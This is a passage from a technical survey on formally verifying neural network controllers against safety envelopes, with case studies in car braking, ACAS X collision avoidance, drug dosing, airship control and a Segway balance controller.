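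An envelope whose tests always fail is vacuously safe but unusable, because it permits no action. Kabra and colleagues therefore require a second proof that, in every state of the invariant, at least one action passes its test. The stop-line envelope meets this requirement because full braking has no test and is always permitted.

### Permissiveness and its price

A permissive envelope rules out few actions other than unsafe ones. The simplest safe envelope for the car permits only full braking. Its proof is very short because the margin never changes, but only one controller satisfies it. The coarse rule of Quesel and colleagues adds a single threshold, calculated for full acceleration. At 16 m, it still excludes a network that brakes at 3 m/s², although that would leave the car a margin of more than 4 m.

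The envelope above admits that network, but it needs a sharper condition, and sharper conditions are easier to get wrong. Suppose a designer overlooked the second case of Room and used the long formula everywhere. For a car at 1 m/s that brakes at 2.5 m/s², the formula requires 0.194 m, but the car needs 0.2 m to stop and would cross the line by 6 mm. The proof would fail, and the designer would have to find the missing case. Sharper conditions also make it harder to check a network against the envelope. Room is quadratic, and *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* notes that off-the-shelf network verifiers accept only linear constraints.

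For safety properties, there is always a most permissive envelope. A designer can merge two safe envelopes for the same plant by permitting an action in a state if either envelope permits it there and that envelope's invariant covers the state. Each action keeps the system inside the invariant of the envelope that permits it, so the merged envelope is safe too. An older form of this idea appears in supervisory control, which restricts the events a machine may perform. There, a maximally permissive solution removes as little behaviour as possible. In *Maximally Permissive Controlled System Synthesis for Modal Logic*, van Hulst, Reniers and Fokkink (2014) define it as a solution that includes the behaviour of every alternative. They also restrict the requirements that users can write, partly to ensure that a unique solution exists.

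### How CESAR fills in the blanks

Engineers usually know which actions a controller has and how the plant moves, but conditions such as Room are harder to find. Kabra and colleagues' algorithm, CESAR, derives them automatically. It takes an envelope sketch that gives the actions, the differential equations and the safety requirement, but leaves blanks for the invariant and the test on each action.

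CESAR treats the sketch as a game between two players. The first chooses the controller's actions and wins if the system stays safe forever. The second chooses how long each cycle lasts, up to T, and wins otherwise. The best invariant is the set of states from which the first player can win. An action passes its test if it is certain to keep the system in that set until the next decision.

One envelope is more permissive than another if its invariant covers more states, or if both invariants cover the same states and the first envelope permits more actions in them. The solution of the game is as permissive as possible, meaning that it is at least as permissive as every other envelope for the sketch.

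However, a controller cannot solve an endless game before each decision. CESAR therefore looks for explicit formulas by making the game harder for the controller's player. At first, this player must choose one action and keep it forever. The restriction is sound because a player who can win with fewer options can also win with more. Kabra and colleagues illustrate the method with a train that can accelerate or brake and must stop before the end of its authorised track. If the train brakes forever, it stays safe as long as its distance to the end point exceeds v²/(2B). CESAR uses this condition as the invariant, then works out when one cycle of acceleration preserves it. Apart from strict inequalities, the results match the car's invariant and its threshold for full acceleration.

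Some systems have to change actions to stay safe, such as a robot that can only move left or down, at constant speed, in a corridor with a bend. In the vertical part, moving down is safe forever. In the horizontal part, the robot has to move left until it reaches the bend and then turn down, because the corridor ends in a wall further left. When only a single action is allowed, CESAR finds only the vertical part safe. It then allows one switch, which adds the horizontal part if the robot travels less than the width of the corridor in one cycle. A faster robot could miss the turn between two decisions. A second switch adds no further states, so CESAR stops.

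To test whether an envelope is optimal, Kabra and colleagues check whether the other player can force an accident from every state outside its invariant. If so, the invariant cannot be larger. The train example is easy to check, because if braking cannot prevent an accident, accelerating cannot either.

CESAR solved all eight benchmarks in 14 to 49 seconds each, and a theorem prover confirmed that every envelope is safe. Six of the envelopes were optimal, including three that needed switches between actions. The other two, for a parachutist and a robot, involved differential equations that the method could not solve exactly, so it had to approximate. CESAR computed the envelopes automatically, but the optimality tests were done by hand. The models are small, and the running time of one step of the method can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the formulas.

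An optimal envelope is optimal only for its sketch. The train's sketch includes only full acceleration and full braking. With the car's numbers, the optimal envelope for this sketch would permit only full braking at 16 m, because the sketch doesn't include gentler braking. That envelope is poorly suited to a network that outputs any number between −5 and 2.

*Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to sketches in which the controller can choose any real number. Its examples include a surgical robot that has to choose how strongly to dampen the surgeon's force so that the tool stays within set boundaries, and a vehicle that has to keep switching direction forever. The new method solved five such problems in 21 to 233 seconds, while CESAR solved none of them. On the eight older benchmarks, its times were within 10 seconds of CESAR's,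 which is unsurprising because it uses CESAR as a component.

The method of Kabra and colleagues did less well on 25 problems in which a quadcopter has to reach a target while avoiding obstacles. It solved 17 and ran out of time on the rest, while the existing tool NYCS solved all 25. But NYCS needs a concrete number for every parameter. Kabra and colleagues' method can leave parameters such as braking strength as symbols, so one envelope covers vehicles with different brakes.

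### Aircraft advisories that can be corrected later

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, developed an envelope for ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for large aircraft. The envelope specifies the encounters in which each of the system's advisories is safe. These advisories tell pilots to climb or descend, whereas those of the ACAS Xu networks tell aircraft to turn. ACAS X is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Its decision table has more than 29 million interpolation regions, too many to verify directly, so Jeannin and colleagues proved the envelope correct and compared the table with it.

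The advisories themselves leave the pilot a choice. "Climb at at least 1,500 feet per minute" permits any faster climb, and any upward acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity until the aircraft reaches that rate. Checking whether the aircraft will pass above an intruder only requires considering a pilot who does the minimum, since every other pilot who complies will be higher. The advisory does not guarantee that the aircraft will pass below an intruder, because the pilot may climb as fast as the aircraft can.

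At first, Jeannin and colleagues accepted an advisory only if the aircraft would stay safe with the pilot following it forever. The engineers developing ACAS X told them this was too restrictive. Early in an encounter, the system tends to issue mild advisories such as "do not climb", which may keep the aircraft apart for only a few seconds but leave time for a stronger advisory later. The same rule would be too strict for the car. At 10 m/s and 20 m from the line, it would permit only braking at 2.5 m/s² or more, because with anything weaker the car would eventually cross the line. The stop-line envelope permits every action there, because the car can still brake later.

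Jeannin and colleagues therefore introduced safeable advisories, which are already safe or can be made safe by later advisories. For a climb advisory, they calculate the lowest and highest positions that the aircraft could reach before the next decision. The advisory is safeable if the strongest climb from the lowest position would take the aircraft above the intruder, or if the strongest descent from the highest position would take it below.

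This more permissive rule also requires assuming a limit on how strongly pilots respond, because a pilot who climbs much faster than advised might be too high to descend below the intruder in time. Typical limits are half the acceleration of gravity and a climb rate of 10,000 feet per minute.

With these limits, Jeannin and colleagues used a theorem prover to prove that no near mid-air collision occurs as long as every advisory is safeable. They designed the rule so that a safeable advisory should always be available at the next decision, but did not formally prove this. The theorem therefore does not rule out an encounter in which the system follows the rule and then has no permitted advisory left.

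Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, turned this idea into a test for networks that imitate a simplified version of the system. A network fails the test only if it gives an advisory that is not safeable when another advisory would have been. If no advisory is safeable, the test excludes the encounter, just as the stop-line rule excludes the car at 8 m.

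The system's advice in those encounters can still matter. The policy that the networks imitate tended to advise "clear of conflict" when a near mid-air collision was imminent and unavoidable. Julian and colleagues corrected this with a change separate from the safeable rule. For the last six seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, the system uses the advisory calculated for the six-second mark.

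### Dependence on the plant model

The main objection to these proofs is that their guarantees depend on the accuracy of the plant model. Jeannin and colleagues assume that the intruder's climb rate and the relative horizontal velocity of the aircraft are constant. They acknowledge that these assumptions "weaken the overall safety guarantees". Real intruders may well manoeuvre, since their pilots are also trying to avoid a collision.

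In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) call the constant-velocity assumption "rigid" and replace it with a game in which the intruder can change its climb rate, or in one model its horizontal direction, within stated bounds. They prove conditions under which the aircraft always has a manoeuvre that prevents a collision, and extend the safeable rule to intruders that manoeuvre. The intruder's manoeuvres must still be bounded, because no strategy can guarantee escape from an aircraft that is strictly more manoeuvrable. Driving models also differ in how the other vehicle may behave. In the cruise control envelope, the car in front keeps a constant speed, while in a highway example from the 2025 paper by Kabra and colleagues, it may brake suddenly.

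Defenders of the approach can reply that the assumptions are at least written down. The stop-line formula shows that the proof depends on braking at B and on a decision at least every T seconds. Engineers can check these assumptions while the system runs. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* uses ModelPlex to turn a proven envelope into a formula that compares the old and new values of the controller's variables. The formula is true only if the envelope permits the change. Engineers can also test the plant model by comparing its predictions with measurements. On a dry road, half a second of full braking should reduce the car's speed by 2.5 m/s. If the speed falls by only 1.5 m/s, the road is too slippery for the proof to apply.

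This reply is limited because a check may reveal a false assumption too late. In the earlier wet-road example, the car is already too close to stop when it first brakes fully, so detecting the problem half a second later cannot keep it behind the line. The most permissive envelope makes this more likely, since it lets the controller use up the whole margin. A designer who expects wet roads can set B to 3 m/s² in the model. The proof then also holds on the wet road, but at 10 m/s the envelope covers only cars at least 16.7 m from the line.

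## Proving that a network chooses only permitted actions

An envelope's safety proof applies to a neural controller if the network never takes an action outside the envelope. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer developed VerSAILLE, a method for proving this before the system runs. It starts from an envelope already proved safe. Engineers can write the envelope themselves, take it from the literature or generate it with a tool such as the one by Kabra and colleagues. VerSAILLE turns the envelope into a query about single evaluations of the network. If a verifier shows that the query has no solution, the network keeps the plant safe for an unlimited time. The verifier can show this without following the plant from one decision to the next.

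### Turning an envelope into a formula

An envelope is a program with free choices, but a network verifier needs a condition on inputs and outputs. Mitsch and Platzer's ModelPlex technique turns the program into such a condition, written as a formula over the variables' old and new values, with a plus sign marking the new ones.

For the stop-line controller, the derivation is short enough to do by hand. The branch a := −B produces the new value a⁺ only if a⁺ equals −B. The other branch picks any number and then tests it, so it produces a⁺ only if a⁺ passes the test. The controller may run either branch, so the conditions combine with "or":

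a⁺ = −B, or (−B ≤ a⁺ ≤ A and Room(a⁺))

Room(a⁺) is the earlier condition Room with a⁺ in place of a. The complete formula also requires d⁺ = d and v⁺ = v, because the controller sets only the acceleration. The formula no longer contains a free choice. If a car is 16 m from the line and moving at 10 m/s, the formula is true for an acceleration of 0.8 m/s² and false for 1 m/s².

ModelPlex guarantees that whenever the formula is true, the envelope permits the step, which is what safety requires. If the formula were false for some permitted steps, proofs based on it would still be correct, but verifiers would reject some networks that never leave the envelope.

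### The query and the theorem

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) illustrates the method with a deliberately unrealistic car. Its controller sets the velocity v directly, at least every T seconds, and must keep the position p above zero. The envelope permits every velocity with p + Tv > 0, and the invariant is p > 0. The query is therefore whether there is any p > 0 for which the network outputs a velocity v⁺ with p + Tv⁺ ≤ 0.

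Suppose T is 0.5 and the network has a single ReLU:

v⁺ = −k × max(0, p − 1)

This network keeps the car still at positions up to 1 and drives it back towards 1 from further out. If k = 1, then p + 0.5v⁺ equals p for positions up to 1 and 0.5p + 0.5 beyond. Both are positive, so the query has no solution and the network is safe forever. If k = 3, the sum beyond position 1 is 1.5 − 0.5p, which is zero or negative when p ≥ 3. At p = 4, the network outputs −9, and half a second later the car is at −0.5.

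In general, the query asks for a state that satisfies the invariant and in which the network's action makes the ModelPlex formula false. If a sound verifier finds that no such state exists, then by the soundness theorem of Teuber and colleagues the following formula is valid:

```
P → [ (network ; plant)* ] S
```

It is the formula already proved for the envelope, with the network in the envelope's place.

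The proof is by induction on the number of decisions. The initial state satisfies the invariant. In any state that satisfies it, the network's action makes the ModelPlex formula true, since otherwise the state would be a solution to the query, which has none. The envelope therefore permits this action. The envelope's proof covers everything the plant can do after a permitted action, so the next state is safe and satisfies the invariant. The network therefore refines the envelope in every state that satisfies the invariant.

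Teuber and colleagues must express the network as a program in the logic to state the theorem. The program assigns an arbitrary number to a⁺, tests whether that number is the network's output for the current state, and copies it to a. The network returns an output for every input, so one number always passes the test, and the test cannot make the proof vacuous. The construction also works for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, although the tool that Teuber and colleagues built handles only ReLU networks. The theorem does not account for rounding, so a deployed network's output may fall just outside the envelope in a state where the exact function's output is just inside.

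### Why the check stops at the edge of the invariant

In the example with k = 1, the network outputs 0 at position −2, where the envelope permits only velocities above 4. A verifier that checked all positions would therefore reject the network. But a car that starts at a positive position never reaches −2, and if it did, the safety requirement would already have failed. The induction uses the network's behaviour only in states that satisfy the invariant, so the query can leave out all other states.

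For the same reason, a network's action at 8 m and 10 m/s does not affect the result for the stop line.

The invariant usually contains more states than a particular network visits. A network that always stays far from the line might still fail the check because of its output at 10 m. Whether this is a false alarm depends on the initial states. In the cruise control model of Teuber and colleagues, the initial condition is identical to the invariant, so the system can start in any state in the invariant and the network has to handle all of them.

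A counterexample shows only that the network chose an action outside the envelope. Under the coarse stop-line rule, even braking at 3 m/s² from 16 m, which is harmless, is a counterexample. Under the finer rule, a counterexample at that point is accelerating too hard, which takes the car over the line if the next decision comes a full half second later. How closely "outside the envelope" matches "dangerous" depends on how permissive the envelope is.

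A network also needs to work only within the range of values it was trained on. Teuber and colleagues therefore allow a limit on each variable and add a test to the plant that discards any run that exceeds the limits. In their cruise control study, the distance to the car ahead ranges from 0 to 100, so the proof does not cover a run in which the car behind drops back to 120 and then catches up too fast. "Unlimited time" thus means for as long as the system stays within the limits, and showing that it does requires a separate argument.

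### Queries that ordinary verifiers cannot take

The toy car's query is linear, and most network verifiers can handle it. The stop-line query is not linear, because its invariant and Room both contain squared terms.

Standard verifiers also take queries in a particular logical form, in which all input conditions hold together and the outputs satisfy one of several listed alternatives. The ModelPlex formula for the stop line doesn't fit this form, because its condition on the acceleration depends on whether the car would stop before the next decision, which depends on both the acceleration (an output) and the speed (an input). Queries for realistic systems mix inputs and outputs in this way at several levels. Those in the aircraft study below had up to 112 distinct elementary conditions, nested up to nine levels deep.

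Teuber and colleagues developed a second method, Mosaic, to break such a query into pieces that standard verifiers accept.

It begins by bounding each curve with straight lines. With B = 5 m/s², the car needs v²/10 metres to stop. This curve bends upwards, so between two points it lies below the straight line that joins them and above its own tangents. For speeds between 5 and 10 m/s, this gives

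1.5v − 5.625 ≤ v²/10 ≤ 1.5v − 5.

A car can certainly stop if it is at least 1.5v − 5 metres away, and certainly cannot if it is less than 1.5v − 5.625 metres away. These linear bounds leave a strip 0.625 metres wide undecided, which shorter speed intervals would narrow. Mosaic adds the bounds to the query and keeps the exact condition for later.

Next, Mosaic divides the input space into non-overlapping tiles. The same linear input conditions are true for every state in a tile. For each tile, Mosaic combines every way in which the outputs could break the specification into a single query. This saves time because many verifiers calculate all outputs that the network can produce from a set of inputs, and would otherwise repeat the calculation for every alternative. In an example from Teuber and colleagues, seven unsafe combinations of inputs and outputs over three input regions take three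 queries instead of seven.

The reduction was largest in the aircraft study. For one of its cases, naive rewriting could produce up to 39 trillion combinations of conditions, though an existing rewriting tool might produce fewer. Mosaic produced 19 thousand queries. Most of the difference comes from discarding contradictory combinations early, such as those that require a height to be both negative and positive. That left about 67 thousand combinations, and grouping them by tile reduced the number by another factor of 3.5.

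Finally, Mosaic rechecks every apparent counterexample exactly. Suppose the linear verifier reports that the network accelerates at a distance of 6.38 m and a speed of 8 m/s. The lower line puts the edge of the invariant at 6.375 m for this speed, so the state seems to be inside. But the car needs 6.4 m to stop, so the state is outside and the network's action there is irrelevant.

Mosaic rechecks counterexamples a whole region at a time. Each counterexample has an activation pattern, and the network is a linear function on the region of inputs that share that pattern. Mosaic passes this function and the exact polynomial conditions to a solver for nonlinear arithmetic, which then handles only the controller's few inputs and none of its ReLUs. If the solver finds a true violation, Mosaic counts the region as a counterexample region, and otherwise discards it. This recheck makes Mosaic complete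 as well as sound, so it reports a network as unsafe exactly when the query has a solution within the value limits. In the worst case, its running time grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs and doubly exponentially with the number of inputs.

General-purpose solvers can in principle handle the whole problem without Mosaic, since they accept polynomials and any logical structure. Teuber and colleagues tried six of them on the larger cruise control network, before and after retraining. None reached an answer, because they ran out of memory, passed the 12-hour limit or returned "unknown". The researchers' own tool took 87 seconds to find violations in the original network and 124 seconds to verify the retrained one.

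### Keeping the query linear

Another way to deal with polynomials is to choose a specification whose nonlinear part does not involve the network. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, did this for a network that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. In their model, a dose raises the concentration to a peak and then wears off exponentially. The height of the peak is proportional to the dose. If r is the peak rise per unit of dose for a given patient, a dose D is safe at the current concentration c when

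c + rD ≤ C,

where C is the highest safe concentration. This condition is linear in c and D because r is a constant.

As in VerSAILLE, the proof is split between two tools. Sirman and colleagues use the proof assistant Rocq to show that any dosing rule that meets the condition keeps the concentration below C after any number of doses, as long as each dose has peaked before the next one. Rocq handles the exponentials and the induction, and an ordinary verifier checks that the network meets the condition. Since r may be irrational, they give the verifier values rounded in the safe direction.

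The linear condition is stricter than it needs to be because it adds the peak of the new dose to the whole current concentration, although the body will have removed some of the old drug by the time the new dose peaks. A network that gives slightly larger doses to account for this removal would fail the check, even if the patient's concentration never exceeded C.

### Cruise control

In the cruise control study, Teuber and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train networks to follow a car moving at constant speed. About 3% of inputs to the larger network, which had 256 ReLUs, led to actions outside the envelope, and a simulated run ended in a crash after one of these actions.

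Teuber and colleagues used Mosaic's complete list of counterexample regions to retrain the network twice, starting about 13% of the training runs in those regions. Afterwards, violations remained only at distances below 0.08 and relative speeds between −2 and 0.1, and the tool verified the rest of the range. Teuber and colleagues suggest that a backup controller could brake fully in the remaining region. The unlimited-time guarantee would then apply to the network and backup together, but not to the network alone, because the induction fails for any run that enters that region.

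This approach was compared with four tools that follow the closed loop for a limited time. On 0.009% of the states, one needed 711 seconds to show that the retrained or original system would be safe for a tenth of a second, and the other three reached no result.

### Collision avoidance for aircraft

The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues checked have 270 ReLUs, in six layers of 45. They are part of a vertical collision avoidance system that uses a separate network for each previous advisory, and each network chooses among nine advisories. Verifiers have handled networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, but only for tiny parts of the input space. This check had to cover the full range of inputs: heights up to 8,000 feet above or below the intruder, vertical speeds up to 100 feet per second, and 6 to 40 seconds until the aircraft meet. It covered only intruders in level flight.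 The envelope and its invariant came from the work of Jeannin and colleagues described earlier.

| Previous advisory | Result | Counterexample regions | Hours to first counterexample | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | none | – | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | Safe | none | – | 0.28 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 49,428 | 0.04 | 5.45 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 34,658 | 0.08 | 5.18 |
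| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5,360 | 0.97 | 4.05 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 11,323 | 0.36 | 4.89 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5,259 | 1.39 | 3.66 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 7,846 | 0.53 | 4.45 |

In one of the counterexamples, the system has issued an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network then switches to an advisory to descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more. Six seconds later, the aircraft come within the distance that counts as a near mid-air collision, which a different advisory could have prevented.

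The number of regions is a poor measure of how dangerous a network is. A region is a set of inputs on which the network is linear, so a network with many small linear pieces can have more regions than one that fails over a larger area.

Like Jeannin and colleagues, the researchers left out "clear of conflict" advisories in both positive results, so the proofs do not establish whether issuing one is safe. A network that always advised clear of conflict would pass the same check vacuously, even with another aircraft on a collision course. This matters in practice because designers want these networks to alert pilots as rarely as possible, and clear of conflict is the advisory that does not alert them.

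The positive results also don't provide a guarantee for a whole encounter, because the system switches to another network when the advisory changes. In an encounter that begins with "do not climb", the system can therefore switch to one of the six networks with counterexamples, but the induction requires every decision in the encounter to stay inside the envelope.

The proof for "do not climb" required the exact recheck. With linear approximations alone, the verifier reported false violations. Teuber and colleagues conclude that the earlier method of Julian and colleagues, which relied on such approximations, could not have proved this network safe.

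When the intruder could climb or descend, even the two networks in the "safe" rows had counterexamples. This part of the study was not exhaustive, but it exposed an ambiguity in the advisories. "Climb at 1,500 feet per minute" could refer to the aircraft's own vertical speed or to its vertical speed relative to the intruder. The two speeds are equal if the intruder flies level, but otherwise a manoeuvre can comply with one reading and violate the other. The counterexamples are based on the relative reading.

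### An airship that never crashed in testing

Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in turbulent wind. After 1.4 million training steps, the network completed a 30,000-step test without a crash, and they expected verification to show that it was safe or nearly so. Instead, they proved that it was unsafe and found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space.

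Training used turbulence drawn uniformly at random, but the envelope has to withstand any turbulence within the stated bounds. The network failed only under particular sequences of gusts, which random sampling almost never produces, so it could do well on average without meeting a worst-case specification. Whether the worst case is the right standard depends on the real wind, which can blow steadily in an unfavourable direction for far longer than independent random gusts would.

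The exact recheck, limited to four seconds per region, confirmed concrete violations in 72 regions, so an unsafe area exists, but its extent is less certain. The remaining regions on the list are potentially unsafe, and some may be artefacts of the linear approximation.

### Highway driving and the meaning of "brake"

Prebet and colleagues applied the method to a published case study in which a network drives a car behind another on a motorway. Their envelope is about accelerations, but the network returns scores for three actions: braking, keeping the car's speed constant and accelerating. The surrounding software carries out the action with the highest score. "Brake" does not determine a single acceleration, because the available braking power may vary between a guaranteed minimum and a maximum.

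They therefore wrote a second controller model with the three scores and proved that it refines the original envelope, so the safety proof also applies to it. From this model, they derived a formula that involves only the network's inputs and outputs. The formula relies on assumptions about the software around the network, for instance that it translates the scores correctly and runs the controller on time. The check would not detect errors in that software.

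Before verifying anything, Prebet and colleagues found that the specification and the simulator defined "brake" differently. In the specification, it means that the car slows down, but in the simulator's default settings, it lowers a target speed by 5 m/s. A car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would therefore get a new target of 15 m/s and accelerate. A proof based on the specification would not have applied to the networks supplied with the case study, so they trained a new network whose actions match the specification.

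This network was unsafe, with 14,917 counterexample regions. Simulations that started in these regions produced 538 crashes with the simulator's usual model of the car in front, and 3,593 when that car braked as hard as it could. Under the usual model, the car in front rarely brakes suddenly, so the network had little opportunity to learn how to respond.

The second attempt used a smaller network, with two layers of 16 units, and made sudden braking common during training. The network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with a braking car in front. Verification still found 11,059 counterexample regions, and simulations started from them produced 4,852 crashes with the usual model and 8,713 with a braking car. The verification allowed for up to three further cars and assumed that each was faster than the one behind it.

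In 181 simulation runs with the usual model and 40 with a braking car, a crash occurred even when the controlled car braked fully, which seemed to contradict the envelope's safety proof. Prebet and colleagues traced these crashes to the simulator, which calculates motion in discrete time steps. These crashes disappeared with finer steps, while almost all of the crashes caused by the network remained.

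Prebet and colleagues treated the written specification as correct and the simulator as wrong throughout the study. They acknowledge that they could do this only because the case study came with a document describing the intended behaviour, which other projects may not have.

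## Comparing a network with a reference controller

An envelope leaves the controller many options, but in some projects the engineers already have a controller they trust and want to replace it with a network. This reference controller gives one exact output for each input. Under ordinary refinement, a network could replace it only if it matched the reference output exactly on every input, which a trained network practically never does. Attala, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Algebraic Semantics for Verifying Intelligent Robotic Control Software*, therefore let the network's outputs differ from the reference by up to a stated amount and prove that they never differ by more.

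Their example is a Segway, a two-wheeled robot that has to balance. Its software sets the motor speeds with three small controllers, for angle, speed and rotation. The network replaces the angle controller, which follows the rule

output = P × x₁ + D × x₂,

where x₁ is the robot's tilt, x₂ is a gyroscope reading of how fast it is tipping, and P and D are constants. The comparison uses values scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

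Attala (2023), in *Verification of RoboChart Models with Neural Network Components*, lists the weights of the network. It has one hidden unit and one output unit, both ReLUs:

h = max(0, 1.22838x₁ + 0.132874x₂ + 0.125424)

y = max(0, 0.744636h − 0.107753)

For inputs between 0 and 1, the hidden unit is always active, so the two lines combine to

y = max(0, 0.915x₁ + 0.099x₂ − 0.014).

The network follows nearly the same kind of rule as the controller it replaces, with a small offset. It cannot match the reference exactly, because when both inputs are close to 0, the network returns 0, while a reference with positive constants returns a small positive number.

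### A network as a set of processes

The RoboStar group at the University of York models robot control software in RoboChart, a diagram language. A RoboChart model contains a robotic platform, which represents the sensors and motors, and one or more controllers that run in parallel and exchange events. State machines normally define a controller's behaviour. Attala and colleagues add a kind of controller defined instead by a neural network's weights, biases and activation function. The angle network exchanges the same events as the state machine it replaces, so the other state machines do not change.

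A tool translates the diagram into Circus, a language that combines communicating processes with mathematical data types. Each unit of the network becomes a process that receives values from the previous layer and sends its output. If the inputs are 0.5 and 0.2, the hidden unit sends 0.766 and the output unit sends 0.463. The model hides the message between the two units, so the other controllers observe only the inputs and the final output.

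A model can also leave open the order in which units in the same layer compute. Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock showed in *Modelling and Verifying Robotic Software that uses Neural Networks* that every order gives the same outputs, so they could use a simpler model with a fixed order in their proofs.

### Traces and refusals

Processes of this kind have several possible semantics, which differ in how much they record. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) explains that the simplest records only traces, which are sequences of observable events. A second adds refusals, the events that a waiting process will not take part in. A third also covers processes that run internally forever without producing another visible event.

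Comparing traces alone would let a useless controller pass. Suppose a controller accepts both inputs and then stops. Every trace of this controller is also a trace of the reference, because the reference also goes through a stage in which it has received both inputs and sent nothing. At that stage, though, the stuck controller refuses to send an output and the reference does not. Attala and colleagues also compare refusals, so a network that conforms must send an output. This is a modest progress property, which a proof that a car never crosses a line does not establish. The property sets no deadline, and engineers specify timing elsewhere in the RoboChart model.

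For proofs, Attala and colleagues write each controller as a reactive contract with three parts. The first gives the conditions under which the controller is free of endless internal activity, and a network always meets them. The second describes the states in which the controller waits and what it may refuse in them. The third describes a completed cycle.

### Conformance within a bound

A network conforms to the reference within ε if it refines a widened version of the reference. Wherever the reference can send an output v, the widened version can send any value from v − ε to v + ε. This means that for every behaviour of the network, the reference has a behaviour with exactly the same inputs and the same sequence of events, in which each output lies within ε of the network's. If ε is 0, conformance is the same as refinement.

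If P = 0.9 and D = 0.1, for example, the reference returns 0.47 for inputs of 0.5 and 0.2. A bound of 0.085 permits any output from 0.385 to 0.555, including the network's 0.463. The bound turns a specification that required one number into one that permits a set of numbers, as an envelope does. It also measures how much freedom the specification leaves, since the permitted interval is 0.17 wide for every input, on a scale from 0 to 1.

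The permitted sets of an envelope are calculated from what is safe, whereas these intervals have the same width everywhere, even in states where the reference's action is only just safe. For example, a reference for the car might choose an acceleration of 0.87 m/s² at 10 m/s and 16 m from the stop line, which is just safe. A network that conforms within 0.1 m/s² may choose 0.97 m/s². The car then needs 16.11 m to stop and crosses the line by 11 cm. The network is also safe if the reference keeps a margin, so that every action within ε of its choice is safe. A reference that chose 0.7 m/s² here would have enough margin.

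### Dividing the proof between two tools

Attala and colleagues combine Isabelle, a proof assistant that can be used to reason about processes, traces and refusals, with Marabou, a network verifier that can search through a network's ReLU states. Isabelle is not built for that search, and Marabou cannot represent processes. Their theorems connect the two by reducing conformance to questions about single evaluations of the network.

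The first theorem applies to references that read all their inputs, send all their outputs and start again with no memory of earlier cycles. The angle controller qualifies because the gyroscope supplies the rate of tipping. A controller that adds up past errors, as many balance controllers do, would not qualify unless another component kept the sum. For references of this form, the network N conforms within ε if

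|N(x) − y| ≤ ε

for every input x and every output y that the reference allows for x.

The word "every" makes this condition stricter than the definition when the reference is open. For example, a reference may permit either 0.2 or 0.8 for some input, with ε = 0.1. A network that returns 0.25 conforms to the definition because 0.25 is within 0.1 of 0.2. But the condition requires an output within 0.1 of both values, which is impossible. The method is therefore sound for open references but of little use unless the permitted outputs are close together. The condition also holds vacuously for any input to which the reference assigns no output, so engineers have to make sure that the reference covers the whole input range.

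The second theorem produces the queries for Marabou. It requires a reference whose output rises with its inputs, as the angle rule does if P and D are positive. Engineers divide the range of each input into intervals, which splits the input space into boxes. Within a box, the reference has its lowest value at the lower corner and its highest at the upper corner. Marabou then searches the box for an input at which the network's output is

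- at least ε above the reference's lowest value, or
- at least ε below the reference's highest value.

If no such input exists, the network stays within ε of every value the reference takes in the box. With the illustrative constants, the reference ranges from 0.47 to 0.48 when x₁ is between 0.50 and 0.51 and x₂ is between 0.20 and 0.21. The network must therefore stay between 0.395 and 0.555, and its actual outputs range from 0.463 to 0.473.

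In the earlier paper, Attala and colleagues used the corners the other way round and searched for outputs at least ε below the lowest value or ε above the highest. Those queries only bound the error by ε plus the amount by which the reference changes across the box, which is weaker than the theorem needs. In the same box, an output of 0.56 at the lower corner would pass, even though the reference returns 0.47 there, an error of 0.09. The 2025 version corrects this.

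Marabou accepts only non-strict comparisons, so Attala and colleagues search for errors of at least ε + 0.000001 instead of errors greater than ε. This leaves a smaller gap, because a negative result for a bound of 0.085 establishes only that errors stay below 0.085001. Engineers who need the exact figure can run the queries with a slightly smaller ε.

The number of boxes also limits how far the method scales. A tighter bound needs smaller boxes, because the reference must change by less than 2ε within each. With 100 intervals per input, a network with two inputs needs 10,000 boxes, and an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs, would need ten billion.

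### Results for the Segway

Attala and colleagues used 100 intervals and obtained a bound of 0.085. They chose ε and had Marabou check it, so the largest actual error may be smaller.

They justify the tolerance by the numerical imprecision of networks, but rounding explains very little of it. Attala ran versions of the network in Java, C++ and Python on 30,000 inputs, and their outputs differed by at most 0.000001. An error close to 0.085 would therefore come almost entirely from training, in which the network learned a slightly different rule.

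The main benefit of the process model is that a proof can cover the whole control software. Attala proved that the original Segway software sets both motors to P times the tilt if P is non-zero, the other constants are 0 and the tilt is within the range from which the robot can recover. With the network in place, the same result holds within a tolerance of ε. The error does not grow on its way to the motors because the software only adds the angle output to the outputs of the other two controllers.

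The property concerns a special setting of the constants, though, and a trained network has no P or D to adjust. The network's error bound applies to the constants used in the Marabou queries, so the property carries over to the network only if those constants satisfy the property's condition. Different constants would require checking the network again or retraining it.

Tools generate the Circus model from the diagram and write it in a form that Isabelle accepts. Translating that form into the logic used to state the theorems was still manual in 2025, although Attala and colleagues were automating it. Marabou can issue a certificate when it finds no violation. Attala and colleagues suggest that Isabelle could reconstruct such certificates, which would remove the need to trust Marabou's answer, but they leave this integration to future work.

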